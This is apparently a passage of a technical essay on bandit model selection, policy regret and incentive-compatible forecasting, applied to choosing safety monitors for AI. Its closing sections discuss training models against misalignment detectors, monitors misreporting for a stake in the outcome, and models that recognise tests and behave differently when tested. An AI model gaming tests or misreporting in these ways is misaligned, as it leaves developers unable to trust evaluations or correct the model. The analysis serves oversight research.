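Afshar and colleagues also tested incorrect priors on a problem with two actions. B-MS recovered from a wrong prior in the meta-learner when one base learner had the right prior, but it did not perform competitively when every prior was wrong. A team choosing among coding agents would struggle to write down a prior over the rewards of every possible program, so the method is better suited to problems with a short list of actions.

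Sharing results among the base learners improved performance in all four of these tests. With sharing, A in the earlier example would also learn from the tasks that B handled, so it would no longer fall behind from lack of use. Sharing is straightforward when a result consists of an action and its reward, but harder when an agent must learn from another agent's long sequence of actions, which it might never have taken itself. Afshar and Pacchiano suggest reweighting such data, but leave the theory to future work.

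### When the environment changes too

All these methods allow for results that are non-stationary because the learner is improving. A change in the tasks is a different problem. In Afshar and Pacchiano's experiments, the best learner changed during training, but the games and control tasks stayed the same.

D3RB and ED2RB assume that contexts and rewards are i.i.d. for any policy. If tasks become harder in autumn, a learner used mostly in autumn will have a worse average than one used mostly in spring, even if it is better at both the harder and the easier tasks. The test could then double the wrong learner's coefficient. Pacchiano and colleagues expected their 2024 results to extend easily to arbitrary contexts, but said that arbitrary rewards would require substantial new work. B-MS also loses its guarantee when tasks change, because it assumes a fixed environment.

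One version of the 2020 elimination method, for linear rewards, lets an opponent choose the contexts. The mix of tasks can therefore change, but the relation between context, action and reward must stay the same.

Corral's guarantee can still hold when losses change over time, if the base learners also have guarantees for changing losses. Agarwal and colleagues combined a learner designed for i.i.d. losses with a more robust one, assuming that contexts came from a fixed, known distribution. The combination has regret of order √T if losses are i.i.d. and T^(3/4) if an opponent chooses them. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, that is a regret of 1,000 in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. Regret is still measured against the best fixed policy, so the guarantee does not cover tracking a best policy that changes.

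*Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2022) extends regret balancing to losses chosen by an opponent. For nested classes of policies, its method has regret of order √T in that setting. If the data are i.i.d. and one policy is clearly best, the regret grows only as log T. Both bounds hold with high probability. Each base learner again needs a claimed regret bound. It must also tolerate importance-weighted feedback and still work when the meta-learner adds actions to its list.

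Following a best action that changes is harder still. If the best of K actions changes S times, a method that knows S can have regret of order √(SKT). Marinov and Zimmert report that methods can adapt to an unknown S when the timing of the changes does not depend on the method's choices, though the bound has an extra T^(3/4) term if the losses are not random. If an opponent can time the changes in response to those choices, there is again a Pareto frontier. The opponent waits until the method has tried the actions often enough to find the best one, then changes which one is best. With S = 100, a method that guarantees regret of order √(KT) for a single change can then have regret of order 100√(KT), ten times what it could have achieved if it knew S.

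## What if candidates or their environment respond to the selection?

The regret bounds so far compare the team with a candidate on the same sequence of cases. If people adapt to whichever monitor the team runs, a different monitor would have faced different cases, so the team can have almost no regret even after a disastrous choice.

Suppose people attempt 100 harmful actions a week for a year. The team starts with a permissive monitor, which misses 20 in the first week. That is enough for abuse to become established, and afterwards every monitor misses 40 a week. If the team had started with its strict monitor, abuse would never have become established, and the monitor would have missed only 5 a week all year.

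| | Week 1 | Weeks 2–52 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team did | 20 | 2,040 | 2,060 |
| Strict monitor, scored on the same cases | 5 | 2,040 | 2,045 |
| Strict monitor, used from the start | 5 | 255 | 260 |

Ordinary regret compares the team's total with the strict monitor's total on the same cases. It is only 15, all from the first week. On the later cases no monitor looks better than any other, so the team sees no sign that it chose badly. Policy regret compares the team's total with the total it would have had if it had used the strict monitor from the start, and it is 1,800.

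### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as a function fₜ of every choice the team has made so far. If the team chose X₁, …, Xₜ and the comparator is a fixed candidate y, then:

- **ordinary regret** = total of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − total of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)
- **policy regret** = total of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − total of fₜ(y, …, y, y)

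In each case, y is the candidate that minimizes the comparator's total. The two regrets are equal if the loss depends only on the current choice. Otherwise, ordinary regret uses an impossible situation for comparison, in which the team runs y but people respond to the monitors it really used. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this setting.

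A team could lower its ordinary regret by choosing badly. If using one monitor provokes so much abuse that every monitor fails in the next round, running it every round keeps ordinary regret small, because the monitors it is compared with fail just as often.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same problem. Two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which players who both keep their ordinary regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6. But tit-for-tat's ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting would have earned more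 against the same cooperative moves.

### When one early choice decides everything

Arora and colleagues proved that no method can keep policy regret low in every environment. For example, a team might choose among 20 monitors over 10,000 rounds. However the team makes its first pick, at least one of the monitors has a 5% chance or more of being that pick. In one possible environment, the first round has a loss of 0, and every later round has a loss of 1 if the team started with that monitor and 0 otherwise.

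The team's expected loss is at least 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500, while any of the other 19 monitors would have had no loss if used from the start. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ordinary regret is zero because all the monitors have the same loss in each round. A team that always starts with the same monitor has a policy regret of 9,999.

Nothing the team does after the first round makes any difference. This can happen even when the environment isn't hostile. If a permissive monitor lets someone steal the company's code, choosing a different monitor later won't get it back.

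### Environments that forget

A guarantee is possible if the environment has *bounded memory*, meaning that the loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues use a method called *mini-batching*:

1. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm pick a candidate.
2. Use that candidate for τ rounds in a row, where τ is larger than m.
3. Give the algorithm the average loss over those rounds, as if they were a single round.

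After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment has forgotten the earlier candidates, so the loss is the same as if the team had used this one from the start. Only the first m rounds can mislead the comparison, and they add at most m to the regret for each batch. If the bandit algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

**policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ**

A longer batch means fewer misleading rounds but also fewer decisions to learn from. The table gives the bound for two monitors and a million rounds, using the bandit algorithm EXP3 and the best batch length for each m. The bound on EXP3's ordinary regret would be 0.3 points per round.

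| Earlier choices that matter (m) | Batch length | Policy regret bound per round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 345 | 8.7 |
| 100 | about 1,600 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | about 7,400 | 41.1 |

Total regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, so halving the regret per round takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could avoid this. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that no method can in general. When losses may drift, an environment with bounded memory can force this rate even if the team sees every candidate's loss. Under bandit feedback, a fixed cost for each switch between candidates is enough to force it, as *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) also proves.

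The faster rate returns if the environment's response follows a stable pattern that the team can learn. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a bound of order √T, ignoring logarithms, for an opponent who reacts to the last m policies by a fixed rule. The opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to m × log T to the bound. The reaction must also change smoothly, with small changes in policy causing only small changes in response. People who suddenly give up when a monitor becomes strict enough would violate this condition. The method keeps a set of models of the opponent that fit the data, acts on the most favourable one, and drops it once it no longer fits.

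Liu and colleagues object that bounded memory is too strong an assumption when both sides react to each other. If users react only to last week's monitoring and the team reacts only to last week's abuse, a choice in week one changes the abuse in week two, which changes the monitoring in week three. The first choice can still matter a year later, although neither side remembers more than a week. They propose a form of regret whose comparator can also react to events, but show that this regret also grows linearly in the worst case unless memory is limited.

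### Trying each candidate for longer

An earlier method also relies on long trials, but does not need a fixed limit on memory. It is the Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. It works in phases:

1. In phase i, pick a candidate at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the one with the best average result so far.
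2. Use it for one round more than the last time it was picked.
3. Update its average, counting only rounds in which it was in use.

A candidate picked 10 times has had 55 rounds of use, and one picked 100 times has had 5,050.

Longer trials can reverse a ranking. In the example from the first section, monitor A missed 10% of harmful actions in old records but 40% once people had adapted to it, while monitor B missed 15% in old records and 20% after adaptation. Suppose people take four weeks to adapt after each switch. In one-week trials, A misses 10% and B misses 15%, so A looks better. In twelve-week trials, A misses 30% on average and B misses 18%. If the team knows that adaptation takes four weeks, it can discard the first four weeks of each twelve-week trial and measure the rates after adaptation, 40% and 20%.

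De Farias and Megiddo proved, without any assumptions, that the method's long-run average is at least as good as the average each candidate achieved while in use. This guarantee helps little in the example at the start of this section, where every monitor the team tried after week one missed 40%.

The guarantee of matching what the best candidate would have achieved alone assumes that the environment is *flexible*. Whatever has happened before, a candidate's expected average performance over the next s rounds must approach a fixed value fast enough as s grows. A mistake can affect results for a long time, provided its effect eventually fades. Under this assumption, the method can learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player.

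The assumption rules out permanent damage, but a team can't confirm it from a year of records, because abuse that would fade in the second year looks the same in the first as abuse that would persist. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the harm done during the trials, which could include twelve weeks of using monitor A before the team discovers that it misses 30%.

### Candidates with a stake in being chosen

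Candidates sometimes respond to selection. If outside firms supply the monitors and charge for each use, each firm gains when the team relies more on its monitor. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies forecasters who want as much weight as possible. Each has a private estimate of a probability but can report a different number. The paper's motivating example is election pollsters, whom the website FiveThirtyEight rated publicly.

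A loss is *proper* if a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting its true estimate. Squared loss is proper, but absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not. A forecaster scored by absolute loss can gain by exaggerating. If its estimate is 49%, reporting zero instead lowers its expected loss from 0.4998 to 0.49.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that a rule for updating weights keeps forecasters' reports honest exactly when the rule is a proper scoring rule. This remains true if forecasters collude to increase their combined weight. Multiplying each weight by 1 − η × squared loss meets the condition, but Hedge's exponential factor does not because it isn't linear in the loss.

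Requiring honest forecasts worsens the team's loss guarantee more when the team must use absolute loss. The table compares the team's worst-case loss with the true loss of the best forecaster in the long run. A deterministic method predicts the outcome with more weight behind it, while a randomised method picks an outcome with a probability based on the weights.

| Method | Forecasters | Team's loss ÷ best forecaster's loss, worst case |
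|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, standard updates | Honest | at most 2 |
| Deterministic, standard updates | Selfish | at least 4 |
| Deterministic, spherical scoring rule | Selfish | at most 3.41 |
| Randomised, standard updates | Honest | at most 1 |
| Randomised, Brier scoring rule | Selfish | at most 2.62 |

The Brier rule is based on squared error. The spherical rule divides the probability p that the forecaster gave the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Both keep reports honest, but neither gets the ratio as low as it can be with forecasters who are honest regardless of the rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that, with selfish forecasters and absolute loss, no natural method's regret per round shrinks to zero.

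The factor of 4 comes from forecasters rounding their estimates to 0 or 1. In the worst case, one forecaster always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the team picks the wrong one every time, losing 1 per round. In each round, the wrong forecaster's real estimate was close to 50%, so its true loss is about 0.5, while the right forecaster was certain of the outcome and has no true loss. The better forecaster is wrong at most half the time, so its total true loss is at most about a quarter of the team's.

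### Competing for a share of the weight

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. If so, forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs, even under squared loss.

Suppose 20 monitors start with equal weights, and the update multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.5 × squared loss. Nineteen monitors report a 0% chance of sabotage, and the last one estimates 50%. If there is sabotage, the other 19 lose half their weight, so the last monitor's remaining weight makes up a larger share of the total. It can therefore raise its expected share by overstating the chance of sabotage. Reporting 64%, which is 14 points above its estimate, raises its expected share slightly, from 6.42% to 6.49%.

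Freeman and colleagues' solution is to update the shares directly:

**new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))**

The monitor's new share is linear in its own loss, so it maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, which requires an honest report. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) recommends linear updates for the same reason.

The honest rule's regret over T rounds with M monitors is at most 2√(T ln M). For 20 monitors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 346, compared with 122 for Hedge. The difference is larger for squared loss, where Hedge with averaged forecasts has a bound of about 6. On data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, the honest rule had almost the same regret as a standard one.

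If the team sees only the chosen forecaster's report, Freeman and colleagues' version has regret of order T^(2/3). *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that this version's worst-case regret is in fact that high. The result covers only this algorithm, so another honest rule might have lower regret.

These rules assume that a forecaster cares only about its share in the next round, but a firm hoping to win a contract at the end of the year would plan further ahead. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, gave the first low-regret method that keeps such forecasters honest. Before each choice, the method picks one forecaster at random for every past round and gives that forecaster a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round.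 It then chooses the forecaster with the fewest points.

A forecaster's report affects only its own chance of a penalty point, so honesty gives it the best chance of winning in every future round. The regret is of order √(TM), ignoring logarithms, which grows much faster with the number of forecasters M than Hedge's √(T ln M). Forecasters must also treat different rounds as independent, which is doubtful if the same saboteur is active for weeks.

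None of these rules would keep a monitor honest if it had a stake in the outcome itself. A monitor that benefits when a particular transcript passes can misreport on that transcript in exchange for a small loss of weight.

### Rejecting models that fail, or training them to pass

Candidates can also respond to a test through training. A *misalignment detector* tests whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some alignment researchers argue that rejecting models that fail such a test is much safer than training a model to pass it.

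Suppose 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer instead penalises failure during training. If a small change would make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change without affecting the model's goals. Every model then passes, and the probability that a passing model is aligned is still 10%. Rejecting models that fail avoids this because no model changes in response to the test.

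The benefit of rejection depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a passing model is aligned with probability about 2%. Defenders of rejection accept this, but point out that rejection gives developers who find misalignment an option besides halting development or training against the detector. Several independent tests would also help. Two tests as good as the first would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

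Another objection is that training runs are not independent. Perhaps alignment is easy and nearly every method works, or it is hard and none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the developer's models are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one, so the eventual pass alone leaves the probability of alignment at 10%. The number of earlier failures changes that probability. It is 50% if the first model passes, but only about 1% if it takes three attempts. Defenders reply that even if alignment is easy, some methods will probably fail, so testing is still useful.

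A published reply to the argument disputes its general conclusion. By Bayes' rule,

**odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)**

Training against the detector brings the ratio of pass rates closer to 1, but it might also raise the share of models that are aligned before the test. If that share rose from 10% to 60% and the test became useless, a passing model would be aligned with probability 60%, which is better than the 50% from rejection. If the share rose only to 30%, rejection would be better. The reply suggests that training early, before a model can easily pass without being aligned, is more likely to improve its goals.

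A developer who can afford only two runs has a 33% chance of getting a passing model by rejection alone. The reply therefore recommends using failed runs to learn which methods to abandon. That is sensible, but it brings back the problems of reusing a test to design new candidates.

Neither side has measured how much training against a detector changes either factor, so the argument doesn't settle which approach is better for real models. It does show that a detector's accuracy on models trained without it is weak evidence of its accuracy on models trained to pass it.

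### Models that recognise tests

Even a detector that developers never use in training can fail if models behave differently when they are tested. In 2026, evaluators reported that some models recognise tests and say so. Whether a model says so does not establish whether it has changed its behaviour.

If the model behaves differently in the test than in use, this breaks the assumption that losses in both come from the same distribution. Even if the test tasks were perfect copies of real ones, the scores would estimate only how the model behaves when it detects a test. As with drift, a larger hold-out set would not correct this.

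Selection can then favour the wrong models. Suppose 90 of the 900 misaligned models in the earlier example recognise the test and always pass. Of the other 810, 81 (10%) pass. With 90 aligned and 171 misaligned models passing, the probability that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 34%. Models that recognise the test make up 10% of the misaligned models before selection and 53% of those that pass.

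If the same 90 models also recognise a second test of the same accuracy, the probability that a model passing both tests is aligned rises only to 45%, instead of 90% as before. A falling failure rate could mean that newer models behave better or that they recognise tests more often. Consensus sampling can protect against a bad minority, but it would not solve the problem because two thirds of the models that passed the first test are misaligned.
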